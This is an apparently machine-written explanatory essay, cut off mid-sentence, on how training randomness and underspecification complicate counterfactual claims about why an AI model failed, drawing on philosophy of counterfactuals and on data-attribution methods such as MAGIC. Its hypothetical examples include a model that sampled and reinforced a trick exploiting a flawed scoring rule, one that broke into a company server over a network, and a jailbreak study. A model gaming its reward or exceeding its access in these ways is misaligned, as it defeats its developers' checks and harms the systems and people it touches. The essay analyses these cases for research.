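# Training randomness and underspecification as obstacles to counterfactual claims about AI model behavior

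## What training randomness is and why it matters for claims about causes

Developers train a modern AI model by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model does well on examples. Parts of this process are random, so two models trained with the same data, code and settings can behave differently. This makes it harder to explain why a particular model went wrong. Such explanations usually rest on a counterfactual claim, which is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different.

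Suppose an investigator claims that a model would not have encouraged users to stop taking their medication if a batch of forum posts had been left out of its training data. To check the claim, the developer deletes the posts and trains again, and the new model gives sound advice. This result alone doesn't confirm the claim, because the second training run also used new random numbers, which might explain the change.

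Some terms help here. The procedure is everything the developer fixes before training: data, code, architecture, settings and training stages. A run is one execution of a procedure from start to finish. A seed is the number that starts the random number generator, and so fixes the random draws that the generator supplies. In the example the developer changed both the posts and the seed:

| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
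|---|---|---|
| With the posts | fails | no run |
| Without the posts | no run | behaves well |

Whether the posts, the seed or both caused the failure depends on how the runs in the two empty cells would have turned out. If seed 2 with the posts would have behaved well and seed 1 without them would have failed, only the seed made a difference. If those two outcomes were swapped, only the posts did. If both missing runs would have behaved well, the failure needed the posts and seed 1 together, so the investigator's sentence is true of the failed run but a poor guide to the next one. If both would have failed, either the posts or seed 1 was enough. Even a full table for two seeds wouldn't show what would happen with the thousands of other seeds the developer could have used.

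So the sentence has at least two readings. One compares the failed run with a run that has the same random draws but no X. Another compares runs with X to runs without X, all with fresh random draws, and measures the difference between their failure rates.

Researchers have built pairs of training runs that share the same random draws. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) starts from a checkpoint (a model's saved weights at one point in training) of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The experimenters repeated the institute's next training stage, 50 billion tokens of text, in the original order under seed 42, but swapped in chosen documents at planned positions. Swapping text, unlike deleting it, keeps all later text in its original position. The institute's own model serves as the run without the documents. Another official run, which used the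 same data in a different order, gives a rough measure of how much two models differ when no documents have been inserted.

### Where chance enters training

A neural network passes data through layers of connected nodes, and its weights are the strengths of the connections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides training into two broad stages. In pretraining, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights after each batch of examples to reduce the errors. Post-training then adapts this base model for use. Supervised fine-tuning continues training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. Reinforcement learning rewards outputs that people or automatic checks approve of and penalizes others.

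*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), for example, documents every stage of training for a later model family from the same institute. The models first trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on another 100 billion tokens rich in math and code, and then on long documents. The reasoning version then went through supervised fine-tuning, tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning.

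Before training begins, the software draws the network's initial weights at random, typically from a bell curve around zero. It also shuffles the data. Each update uses one small batch and starts from the weights that the previous update left, so a different order changes how the weights develop. Some procedures add dropout, which switches off randomly chosen nodes at each step to keep the network from fitting its examples too closely. *A Survey on Reproducibility by Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) points out that repeating such a run exactly requires knowing which nodes were off at each step.

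Language models can have fewer sources of training randomness. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) studies prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. In the models it uses, one pretraining seed sets both the initial weights and the data order, and dropout is off. Their post-training starts from the pretrained weights, so the post-training seed sets only the order of the examples.

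Reinforcement learning adds another source of randomness because the model generates its own training data. It responds to a prompt by drawing each token at random from the probabilities it assigns. A scoring rule rates the responses, and the update makes the highly rated ones more probable. A response that is never sampled cannot be rewarded. Suppose any given response has a one-in-a-million chance of containing a trick that exploits a flaw in the scoring rule, and a run samples a million responses. If that chance stays constant, about 63% of runs will sample the trick at least once and 37% never will. The runs that sample it may then reinforce it.

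Computer arithmetic is another source of randomness. Computers round numbers, so a sum can depend on the order in which the terms are added. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 comes to 1.00 from left to right, because each small term is lost in rounding, but to 1.01 if the small terms are added first. GPUs, the chips that do most training, add many terms in parallel and do not always keep to one order. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, measured a difference of 0.003% in the output of a single operation. Seeds do not control this effect, so a fixed seed does not guarantee a repeat of the run unless the effect is switched off. In the software library they tested, switching it off was the only way to control it and reduced speed by roughly 15%.

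Training amplifies small differences, so even a discrepancy of 0.003% can matter. Summers and Dinneen trained a small image classifier 100 times for each source of randomness while holding the other sources fixed. Whichever source they varied, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.22 to 0.25 percentage points, and pairs of models disagreed on 10.5 to 10.7% of test images. Varying all the sources at once added almost no variability. They then altered one weight of the starting network by the smallest step that the computer can represent. After three passes through the data, the altered network had 41.27% accuracy and the unaltered one had 30.85%. Both finished near 90%, but over many repetitions this tiny change produced roughly as much variability as any other source. The final models also varied nearly as much when the researchers kept everything identical for the first 50 of 500 passes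 and only then introduced randomness, so the start of training is not especially sensitive.

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports that, for very short training runs of image models, varying just one of three sources of randomness (initial weights, data order, random alterations of the images) produced 25 to 40% less variance in accuracy than varying all three. Each source alone therefore produces 60 to 75% of the total variance, so the three shares add up to far more than 100%. An investigator should not expect to assign a clean percentage of the difference between two models to data order.

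Language models trained with different random seeds can also differ in their predictions. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared such models' next-token predictions over the course of training. The predictions first became more similar, then diverged sharply. Those of larger models slowly became more similar again, but those of smaller models never did.

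Developers also choose among training attempts, which adds a source of variation that random seeds don't capture. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues ran the 100-billion-token stage twice in parallel and merged the results, tried four learning rates in supervised fine-tuning, and later continued their best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days. When two attempts score about the same, a little noise in the evaluation could determine which one is released. A claim about what would have happened to a released model has to account for that choice as well.

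Training randomness differs from the randomness a user sees when asking a chatbot the same question twice. In that case the weights stay fixed, and the software draws each answer from the model's probabilities. Chang and colleagues separated the two by collecting 20 responses from every model to every prompt and comparing rates of non-refusal. Twenty responses give only a rough rate, so even two identical models would not match perfectly. The researchers estimated that noise by comparing each model's odd-numbered responses with its even-numbered ones, and corrected for it. After this correction, models from different pretraining seeds still differed in which prompts they tended not to refuse. An investigator therefore needs to specify whether "the failure" means one bad answer, which a second draw from the same weights might have avoided, or the model's tendency to give such answers, because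 only the tendency is a property of the training run.

### Underspecification

Random draws explain how two training runs come to differ, but not why the difference survives training when both models have the same data and objective. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, attribute this to underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on held-out test data, which consists of examples from the same source as the training data that the developer sets aside for testing.

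In their notation, the procedure searches a class $\mathcal{F}$ of possible predictors for one with low risk,

$$\mathcal{R}_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}[\ell(f(X),Y)],$$

which is the average error $\ell$ of a predictor $f$ on inputs $X$ with correct answers $Y$ from the training distribution $P$. Many predictors come close to the lowest achievable risk. They form a set $\mathcal{F}^*$, and a procedure that is sensitive only to this risk has no basis for preferring one member to another, so it returns an arbitrary one. This does no harm while inputs resemble $P$. On other inputs the members of $\mathcal{F}^*$ can behave very differently.

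D'Amour and colleagues compare the situation to a system of linear equations with too few equations. Two equations in three unknowns will do:

$$x + y + z = 6, \qquad x + y - z = 2.$$

Together, the equations require only that $x + y = 4$ and $z = 2$. The triples (1, 3, 2), (4, 0, 2) and (−10, 14, 2) all satisfy them. A solver that must output a single triple will always output $z = 2$, but its value of $x$ has to come from something other than the equations, such as its starting point.

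Some failures are likewise common to every solution, while others appear only in some. If the failure is "$z$ equals 2", every solution has it. If the failure is "$x$ exceeds 3", then (4, 0, 2) has it and (1, 3, 2) does not, though both solve the equations. A structural failure is one that the data or the objective pushes every run towards, so identically trained models share it. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied on surgical ink. Doctors had marked the lesions they judged cancerous, so ink predicted cancer in the training images, and any model that minimized its error would use it, which is why retraining with another seed should not help. A failure from underspecification arises when a sound rule and a shortcut fit the data about equally well, and identically trained models need not share it. In tests on image, text and health-record models, D'Amour and colleagues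 found that changing something as arbitrary as the seed could change behavior outside the training distribution while ordinary test scores held steady.

This distinction affects how much we can learn from retraining the model without the forum posts. If the medication failure is structural, nearly any rerun with the posts would show it, so a single run without them that doesn't show it is strong evidence that the posts caused it. If the failure comes from underspecification, it may be absent from that run because of training randomness rather than because the posts were deleted.

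Underspecification and randomness usually occur together, but they are distinct. If a developer fixed every seed and made the arithmetic exact, the procedure would return the same model each time, but that model would be as arbitrary a member of $\mathcal{F}^*$ as before. Small variations in training can also have little effect. Summers and Dinneen found that changing one bit of a linear model's starting weights hardly alters its training path.

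The definition of underspecification assumes a held-out test from the training distribution. Current chatbots go through several kinds of post-training and have no single such test, so someone has to decide which scores count as ordinary. Many failures will probably also depend on both the data and the random draw. If 70 runs in 100 show a failure, the data clearly make it likely, but whether a particular run shows it still depends on chance.

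### Kinds of failure and single failures

How much run-to-run variation weakens a causal claim depends on whether the claim is about a kind of event or a single event. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) contrasts "drowsy driving causes crashes", a type-level claim, with "the drought caused the famine", a token-level claim. For AI models, a type-level claim would be "this data makes such failures more likely", and a token-level claim would be "this data caused this failure". The type-level claim can be true when the token-level claim is false, just as a drowsy driver may crash because the brakes gave out.

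Developers' accounts can mix type-level and token-level claims. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes finding "the root cause" of the habit OpenAI's models had of bringing up goblins and gremlins. The company removed a reward signal that favored goblins and filtered creature words out of the training data, "making goblins less likely to over-appear". The claim that these changes make goblins "less likely" is type-level, but the claim about the root cause in existing models is token-level and needs its own evidence. Because OpenAI changed the reward and the data together, a drop in goblins in a later model would not by itself show which change was responsible.

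There are four main views on whether the claim "the failure would not have occurred without X" is determinately true or false. The skeptical view draws on the philosopher Alan Hájek, who argues in *Most Counterfactuals are False* that any real chance of a different outcome makes a flat claim about what would have happened false, so someone investigating a single failure can only give probabilities. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, instead fix the initial weights, data order and other random draws, so that the question of how this specific model would have turned out on different data has an exact answer. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, treat a single checkpoint as one artifact of a random process, which suggests making causal claims about the training procedure instead of the checkpoint and testing them across many seeds. On the fourth view, serious failures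 are mostly structural, so almost any run of the same procedure would have shown them and the choice of comparison run makes little difference.

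## The view that a single failure has no determinate counterfactual

Take again the claim that a model would not have encouraged users to stop taking their medication without the forum posts in its training data. The skeptical argument against this claim has two premises:

1. If the developer had left the posts out, training might still have ended in a model that gives the bad advice.
2. If training might have ended in such a model, then it is not true that it would have ended in a sound one.

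So the investigator's claim is not true. Some philosophers would call it false, and others would say it has no truth value.

This view of model failures combines two literatures. Philosophers who study conditionals defend the inference from "the outcome might have been different" to "it is not true that the outcome would have been the same", mostly with examples about coins and lotteries. Experiments on training suggest that a run might have gone differently.

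Those experiments don't show that every failure could have happened without the posts, so this one might still depend on them. A single failing run without the posts would prove that it doesn't, but no number of sound runs could prove the dependence, although each one makes a high failure rate without the posts less likely.

### "Would" and "might"

Lewis (1973) sets out the theory behind the second premise in *Counterfactuals and Comparative Possibility*, and his book *Counterfactuals* develops that theory at length. It uses possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have been. Roughly, "if A were the case, C would be the case" is true if C holds in all the A-worlds (worlds where A holds) closest to ours, where closeness means overall similarity.

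Robert Stalnaker had earlier proposed that there is always exactly one closest world. Lewis objects that worlds can tie. If the composers Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, both might have been French or both Italian, and perhaps nothing favors either option. On Lewis's theory, C has to hold in all the tied worlds, so "they would have been French" and "they would have been Italian" are both false, while "they would have been French or Italian" is true.

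Lewis writes $A \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} C$ for the "would" conditional and uses it to define the "might" conditional:

$$A \mathrel{\Diamond\!\!\rightarrow} C \;=\; \neg\,(A \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} \neg C).$$

So "the run might have failed without the posts" means that it is false that the run would have been sound without them. The skeptic's step from "might" to "not would" therefore holds by definition. If a failing run and a sound run tie for closest, "the model would have failed" and "the model would have been sound" are both false.

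Hájek needs to assume only that "it would land heads" and "it might land tails" cannot both be true of the same toss. His argument doesn't depend on the definition or the notion of closeness. People treat the two claims as incompatible when they dispute that a coin would land heads by pointing out that it might not. He also argues directly from chance. If some further fact settled how an untossed coin would have landed, the toss would not have been a matter of chance.

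A high chance of a sound model is not enough to make the counterfactual true either. Suppose that 99% of runs without the posts are sound, and that this is enough to make "it would have been sound" true. Now imagine a thousand such runs. By this standard each run would have been sound, so all thousand would have been. But the chance that all thousand are sound is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.004%. The chance of at least one failure is therefore far above 99%, so by the same standard at least one run would have failed, which is a contradiction. Hájek makes this argument with a coin that has a one-in-a-million chance of tails. It works for any threshold short of certainty, because one can always imagine more tosses. It assumes that separate "would" claims about the same situation together imply the joint claim, which Lewis and Stalnaker both accept.

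Hájek concludes that even "if I were to jump, I would come down" is false, since quantum mechanics allows a tiny chance that I wouldn't. He reports that many philosophers find this crazy. He argues that we can still reasonably assert such sentences, because "if I were to jump, I would very probably come down" is true, and treating a very high chance as a certainty is only a small error.

An investigator who says flatly that a model would not have failed without the posts ignores the chance that it would have failed anyway, and for training failures that chance can be large. The claim will mislead nobody if one run in a million fails without the posts, but it will mislead people if three in ten do, and then the investigator should state the rate instead. This advice doesn't depend on whether Hájek is right about jumping, so an investigator can take it without becoming a skeptic about everyday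 counterfactuals.

Counterfactual claims about rates have difficulties too. Hájek points out that "if the coin were tossed, its chance of heads would be 1/2" can be false, because a feeble toss from an inch above the ground might have a different chance. "Without the posts" is vague in a similar way until the investigator specifies what text, if any, replaces them and what else in the procedure stays the same.

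### Giving the claim a probability

Stalnaker's "A Defense of Conditional Excluded Middle" (1981) rejects the skeptic's conclusion that both answers can be false. Conditional excluded middle is the principle that

$$(A \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} C) \lor (A \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} \neg C)$$

holds for any A and C. Applied to the example, either the model would have failed without the posts or it would not have. *Defending Conditional Excluded Middle* sums up the dispute over the two composers: Lewis argues that both conditionals are false, whereas Stalnaker holds that each is indeterminate but that their disjunction is true.

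A disjunction of two indeterminate sentences can be true if one handles ties between worlds by arbitrary choice. A sentence then counts as true if it is true whichever tied world one picks, false if it is false whichever one picks, and indeterminate otherwise. "The model would have been sound" is true if one picks a sound run and false if one picks a failing run, so it is indeterminate. "It would have been sound or it would have failed" is true whichever run one picks, so it counts as true.

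Hájek replies that such counterfactuals are false, not merely indeterminate. A coin with a positive chance of tails determinately might land tails, and if this conflicts with "it would land heads", then "it would land heads" is false. But Stalnaker reads "it might" as something like "for all we know, it would", which removes the conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) notes that Lewis's definition of "might" remains controversial.

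The choice between the two theories affects how confident an investigator can be. Suppose that 70% of runs without the posts are sound, and that the failed run gives no further evidence about how its counterpart would have gone. It then seems natural to be 70% confident that the model would have been sound without the posts. On Hájek's view, that confidence should be about zero, because the claim is known to be false. Mandelkern (2018), in *Talking About Worlds*, argues that judgments of confidence are evidence against Lewis's link between "would" and "might" and for conditional excluded middle. Todd, Rabern and Schwarz, in *Illusions of Commutativity*, report that this principle has recently become more popular, apparently because the linguistic evidence for it is strong. For instance, denying that a coin would have landed heads seems equivalent to saying that it would not have.

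But it is hard to say what the 70% confidence is about. If no fact settles how the run would have gone, there seems to be nothing for that confidence to be right or wrong about. Stefánsson (2017), in *Counterfactual Skepticism and Multidimensional Semantics*, proposes that there are such facts and that they are primitive, meaning that nothing else about the world makes them true. This view may have a serious drawback. *Consequences of conditional excluded middle* argues that the principle entails that physicalism is false, and accepts that result.

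Investigators can mostly avoid this dispute by moving the probability inside the conditional, as in "Without the posts, the model would have had a 70% chance of being sound." Hájek allows that sentences of this kind can be true, and they don't require the assumption, something like conditional excluded middle, that is needed for "There is a 70% probability that the model would have been sound without the posts."

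### Causing a failure by raising its chance

Even if the skeptic is right about the counterfactual, the posts may still have caused the failure. Lewis (1986), in *Postscripts to "Causation"*, extends his theory of causation to events that happen by chance. Suppose X occurred, the failure then had some chance of occurring, and it did occur. On his account, if that chance would have been much lower without X, then X was a cause of the failure, even though the failure might have happened anyway.

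Lewis's example is a bomb wired to a randomizer. If someone sets the randomizer to a low probability and the bomb goes off anyway, that person caused the explosion. "Much lower" means lower by a large factor, so a drop from 1% to 0.1% counts as much as a drop from 100% to 10%. Forum posts that raised the chance of the bad advice from 0.1% to 1% could therefore have caused it, even though 99% of runs with the posts would not have produced it.

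Lewis's comparison uses the chances in a single case, as they stand immediately after the cause. These can differ from the failure rate of the whole training procedure. If the posts came up halfway through training, the weights by then may already have made the failure more or less likely than it was at the start. The comparison is therefore closer to continuing training from one checkpoint with and without the posts than to restarting with new seeds.

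Lewis considers an opponent who finds this too hasty. Suppose the effect had an 88% chance with the cause and would have had a 3% chance without it. The opponent concludes that the effect probably would not have happened without the cause, so there is a 97% probability that this is a case of causation. Lewis answers that this presupposes a hidden fact about what would have happened. The laws and the history up to that time fix only a chance, and he sees no good reason to add a further fact. He thinks this is definitely a case of causation, but of a probabilistic kind.

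He also holds that a chance event can have a cause even though nothing caused it to happen rather than not happen. On this view, an investigator could say that the posts caused the bad advice, but not that they explain why this run produced it when another run with the same posts did not.

Comparing chances can still give the wrong answer about a single failure. *A Probabilistic Analysis of Causation* describes two well-known kinds of counterexample to the simple idea that causes are whatever raises the probability of an effect. In one kind, a cause doesn't raise the chance of its effect. Suppose a developer replaces a reward signal that nearly always produces a failure with one that seldom does, and the new signal happens to produce it. The replacement lowered the chance of failure but helped to cause this one. Lewis handles such cases by tracing a chain in which the replacement made the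 model more likely to learn the behavior from the new signal, and learning it there made the failure more likely.

In the other kind of counterexample, something raises the chance of an effect without causing it. Both the forum posts and a badly designed reward might make bad medical advice more likely. If the model in fact learned the advice entirely from the reward, the posts raised the chance of failure but did not cause it. Lewis's condition seems to wrongly count the posts as a cause, because he takes a large enough increase in chance to imply causation. An investigator would also need evidence of how the failure arose, such as whether the behavior appeared before or after training with the reward began.

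### Conditions that every failing run needs

The skeptical argument does not apply when the failure could not have happened without X. Suppose that a model breaks into a company's server over a network. Without network access, it could not have done so under any seed. It is then false that the intrusion might have happened anyway, so the investigator can say flatly that it would not have. Hájek accepts counterfactuals of this kind, in which the "if" part guarantees the rest. Lewis's original theory of causation covers such cases too, since the effect would have had no chance of occurring without the cause.

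The investigator has to describe the condition carefully, because switching off one connection doesn't rule out a network intrusion if the model could have reached the server through another. Removing every route to the server does rule it out. An engineer can often determine whether the developer's proposed change would have done that by examining the computer system, without retraining the model.

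Some conditions come close to being necessary. Suppose a model reveals a password of 20 random letters and digits that appears in just one training document. A model trained without that document could still produce the password by luck, but if it picked each character uniformly at random from the 62 possibilities, the chance would be about 1 in $10^{36}$ per attempt. Hájek would still call "it would not have revealed the password" false, but the chance is too small to affect any decision.

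Few training-data explanations are like this. Bad medical advice can come from many documents, or from a general tendency to agree with users, so removing one batch of posts seldom rules out such advice. Even a condition that every failing run needs can be uninformative, such as the electricity that the intrusion required. Lewis similarly notes that the Big Bang is a cause of every death but didn't kill anyone. Network access is worth citing because a developer can restrict it and still have a useful model.

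### Whether seeds involve real chance

So far the argument has treated training as a matter of chance. But random number generators are usually pseudorandom. They compute every draw from the seed by a fixed rule, so with exact arithmetic nothing in training is left to chance. Lewis calls chance of this sort "counterfeit" because it only reflects our ignorance of details that settle the outcome. He grants that his imagined opponent would then be right that there is a definite fact about whether the effect would have happened without the cause, and that 97% would be a reasonable degree of confidence in it.

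The skeptic can reply that "without the posts" still doesn't specify which run to imagine. Hájek uses such gaps to extend his argument to deterministic processes. He describes a thin glass with one small tough spot. "If someone struck the glass, it would break" is false, because the blow might land on the tough spot. This holds even if the exact position of the blow determines the result. Similarly, "if we were in Rome or Baghdad, we would be in Italy" is false, and adding Naples and Venice to the list doesn't make it true. "A run without the posts" likewise covers runs with every possible seed and on different hardware. If even one of them fails, it is not true that such a run would have been sound.

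The natural response is to keep the failed run's seed, since removing some posts gives no reason to change it. Lewis's theory offers some support, because his closest worlds do not differ from ours without reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most theories let context help determine which facts stay fixed. Its example is a pair of claims from the philosopher W. V. Quine, that if Caesar had been in charge in the Korean War he would have used the atom bomb, and that he would have used catapults. Either can sound right, depending on whether the conversation is about his brutality or his choice of weapons. Similarly, someone asking about this failed run may hold its seed fixed, while someone asking about the next release has no reason to.

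Hájek doubts that context helps much. Even if we hold Caesar's brutality fixed, he might have used chemical weapons, and if we hold his ancient arsenal fixed, he might have used slingshots. Similarly, Summers and Dinneen found that differences in rounding can change the final model even when the training seed is fixed. To answer the skeptic, an investigator would have to fix the arithmetic as well as the seed. Hájek concedes that a counterfactual can be true when the process is deterministic and the "if" part is precise enough to settle the outcome.

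## The view that fixing the run's randomness makes the answer determinate

Training data attribution estimates how a model's behavior depends on particular training examples. Ilyas and Engstrom set it up so that both of Hájek's conditions hold. Most earlier methods predict how a newly trained model would behave on average if some examples were missing. But an investigator usually wants to know about one model, such as the one that told users to stop taking their medication. Ilyas and Engstrom fix that model's random draws, so the model and any measurement of it depend only on the data.

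Their argument for this setup starts from the error of a prediction. Let $w$ describe a dataset, $f(w)$ the measured behavior of a model trained on it, and $\hat f(w)$ a prediction of that behavior. Averaged over the randomness of training, the squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f(w)-f(w))^2\big]=\underbrace{\big(\hat f(w)-\mathbb{E}[f(w)]\big)^2}_{\text{reducible}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(w)-\mathbb{E}[f(w)])^2\big]}_{\text{irreducible}}.$$

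The prediction error has a reducible part, which is the prediction's distance from the average model, and an irreducible part, which is the variance between runs that no choice of data explains. Suppose that without the forum posts, half of all runs give the bad advice 10% of the time and the other half give it 70% of the time. The best prediction from the data is 40%, which is off by 30 percentage points in every run. Once the investigator fixes the random draws, only one of the two outcomes is possible and the irreducible part is zero.

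Fixing the run's randomness makes the claim about the failed model either true or false, but the developer can't use that claim to predict what the next run will do. For that prediction, Ilyas and Engstrom suggest averaging such single-model answers over many seeds.

### Differentiating through a training run

The direct way to get the answer is to retrain the model without the posts, using the same random draws. An investigator who doesn't yet know which documents to suspect would need a separate run for each candidate. Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, estimates all the answers in a single calculation.

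It gives each training example $i$ a weight $w_i$ that multiplies the example's loss during training. (These are separate from the weights of the network.) A value of 1 is ordinary training, and 0 means the example is absent. MAGIC then calculates how the final output would respond to a tiny change in each $w_i$. Write $s_t$ for the state of training at step $t$, which includes the network's weights and any running averages that the training algorithm keeps. Each step computes $s_{t+1}=h_t(s_t,w)$, and the output is $\phi(s_T)$. Starting at the end of the run and moving backward, the method tracks $\Delta_t$, the sensitivity of the output to the state at step $t$:

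$$\Delta_T=\nabla\phi(s_T),\qquad \Delta_t=\Big(\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial s_t}\Big)^{\!\top}\Delta_{t+1}.$$

Adding up what the example weights contribute at each step gives the full gradient:

$$\nabla_w f=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Big(\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial w}\Big)^{\!\top}\Delta_{t+1}.$$

This is called unrolled differentiation because it treats the whole run as one long formula. To predict what the output would have been if a set of examples had been left out of training, one subtracts their entries in the gradient from the actual output. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* that one gradient therefore yields a prediction for every possible set of removals.

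Two steps of training are enough to see how this works. Take a model with a single network weight $\theta$ that starts at 0. Step 1 trains on example $a$, which pulls $\theta$ towards 4, and step 2 trains on example $b$, which pulls it towards 6. Each step closes half the gap, scaled by the example's weight:

$$\theta_1=\theta_0+\tfrac12 w_a(4-\theta_0),\qquad \theta_2=\theta_1+\tfrac12 w_b(6-\theta_1).$$

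With $w_a=w_b=1$, $\theta$ goes from 0 to 2 to 4. Let the output be the final $\theta$, so $\Delta_2=1$. A change in $w_b$ changes the output at a rate of $\tfrac12(6-2)=2$. Step 2 halves any change in $\theta_1$, so $\Delta_1=\tfrac12$. A change in $w_a$ changes $\theta_1$ at a rate of $\tfrac12(4-0)=2$ and therefore the output at a rate of 1.

The prediction is therefore $4-1=3$ without $a$ and $4-2=2$ without $b$, and retraining gives exactly these numbers. Without both examples the prediction is $4-3=1$, but a model trained on neither stays at 0. The linear estimate fails here because it cannot account for the interaction between the two examples. Step 2 undoes half of what step 1 did, so removing $a$ lowers the output by 2 instead of 1 once $b$ is gone.

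In a real run, the backward pass needs every intermediate state in reverse order, and there are far too many to store. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, save a few states and recompute the others by rerunning short stretches of training. With 1,000 steps and repeated splits into ten segments, this takes storage for roughly 30 states and about four times the computation of training once. The reruns must reproduce the original exactly, which is itself a practical problem.

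### How well the estimates match retraining

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by deleting random subsets of the training data, retraining with the same random draws, and comparing the predicted losses with the actual ones. For a small image classifier with 1% of the data removed, the rank correlation was 0.96, against 0.25 for the best earlier method. For the language model Gemma-2B, which they fine-tuned on instructions, it was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than chance. The comparison is a little unfair to the earlier methods, since they were not designed to predict one particular model.

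For each output, MAGIC uses three to five times as much compute as training the model. The two earlier methods in the comparison were 20 to 100 times slower for a single output on the image classifier, but they need little extra compute for additional outputs. Chen and colleagues reduce the compute MAGIC needs for many outputs by differentiating combinations of them.

The estimates get worse as more data is removed, and Ilyas and Engstrom found a clear decline by the time they had removed 20%. The forum posts might be far less than 1% of the data, but they are not a random subset. Documents that all teach the same thing may well interact more strongly than random ones do, as $a$ and $b$ did above.

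MAGIC also requires smooth training, meaning roughly that doubling a small change in an example's weight doubles the change in the output. Engstrom and colleagues found that standard training often isn't smooth and that its gradients can be infinite, so they modify the training procedure. A developer can use the modified procedure for a future model, but an investigator can't change how a failed model was trained, and retraining it with the modified procedure might not reproduce the failure. Ilyas and Engstrom mention a simpler fix, starting the calculation a few hundred steps into training, but this leaves out the effect of everything the model saw before that point.

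Long runs are harder still. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on web text and arithmetic. In a run of 30,518 steps, the backward sensitivities grew by 0.4 to 0.5% per step, and 44.7% of the scores overflowed. Capping the growth made every score finite, but the scores then correlated with retraining at only 0.17 and 0.22 on two seeds, which is indistinguishable from chance. The correlation was between 0.86 and 0.99 over stretches of 100 steps from saved checkpoints of a larger model. In one series on the smaller model, it dropped to 0.28 at 200 steps and −0.08 at 400, though a different batch size might have changed those limits.

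Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, trace most of the error in methods of this kind to a mismatch between the formula and the training algorithm actually used, and to the linear approximation. The approximation's error grows with the learning rate (the size of each update) and accumulates over the remaining steps. After they corrected the mismatch, lowering the learning rate a hundredfold on a small image classifier raised the correlation from 0.21 to 0.79.

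MAGIC is currently much more informative about a short stretch of late training than about the whole of pretraining. The counterfactual remains determinate despite MAGIC's errors, because retraining with the same random draws gives a single answer.

Even a determinate answer may not show that the document's content mattered. Summers and Dinneen got a different model by making a tiny change to one initial weight, and deleting a document is a larger disturbance. Two runs with identical random draws can therefore produce very different models for reasons that have little to do with what the document said. Suppose that deleting the forum posts would have prevented the failure, but so would deleting an equally long batch of recipes. Then this model would not have failed without the posts, but their content hardly explains the failure. An investigator can check for this by deleting unrelated documents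 and retraining with the same draws.

Lee and colleagues ran a control of this kind. They continued training from one checkpoint on data without any worked arithmetic examples, and the model solved 0 of 200 test problems on all three seeds. When they deleted an equal number of random blocks instead, it solved 148 on average, so the content of the deleted data clearly mattered. But their scores for individual blocks were specific to the run, because the rankings correlated at only 0.00 to 0.08 between seeds. Even if a particular document caused a failure in one run, we may be able to infer almost nothing about its effect in others.

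### What takes the place of the removed data

An investigator who fixes all the random draws still has to specify what the model trains on at the steps where the posts would have appeared. MAGIC sets the posts' weight to zero, which leaves their places in the batch empty. The OLMo 2 experiment puts other text there. A developer could also delete the posts and close the gap, but shuffling the shorter list with the same seed would generally produce a different order.

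These choices can reverse the answer, even though each gives an exact one. In the two-step example, leaving $a$'s place empty lowers the output from 4 to 3. If an example that pulls $\theta$ towards 8 replaces $a$, $\theta$ goes from 0 to 4 to 5, so removing $a$ raises the output.

Training may also use the same example several times. Deng and colleagues define removing an example as leaving it out of one update, whereas giving it zero weight in MAGIC leaves it out of every update.

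It usually helps to ask what the developer would have done. A company that filtered out the posts would probably have trained on the same total amount of text, so the natural comparison is a run in which other text replaces the posts, and the investigator should specify the replacement text.

### Influence functions and the question they answer

Many attribution methods never follow the training run at all. Influence functions, which come from statistics, start from the finished weights $\theta^*$ and estimate what they would have been without an example $z$:

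$$\theta_{-z}\approx\theta^*+\frac1N H^{-1}\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(z,\theta^*).$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, and the matrix $H$ describes how the average loss curves around $\theta^*$. The formula works well for models such as regularized logistic regression, where training has a single best solution and reaches it from any starting point. Neural networks have many solutions, and developers usually stop training before it reaches any of them exactly.

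Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, compared such estimates with the results of retraining. They deleted one example at a time from the training data of five networks that recognize handwritten digits, and retrained each network from its initial weights. The correlation between the estimated and actual changes in test loss ranged from −0.55 to 0.45, so using the same initial weights was not enough to make the estimates match the retraining results.

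They split the discrepancy into five parts. Three reflect a difference in the question being answered. Influence functions in effect start from the finished weights instead of the initial ones, penalize moving far from the finished weights, and ignore the changes that further training would bring anyway. The other two parts are errors from the linear approximation and from solving the equations inexactly. The first three parts accounted for most of the discrepancy.

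Bae and colleagues then worked out which question the estimates do answer. They call the answer the proximal Bregman response function. It is the result of minimizing

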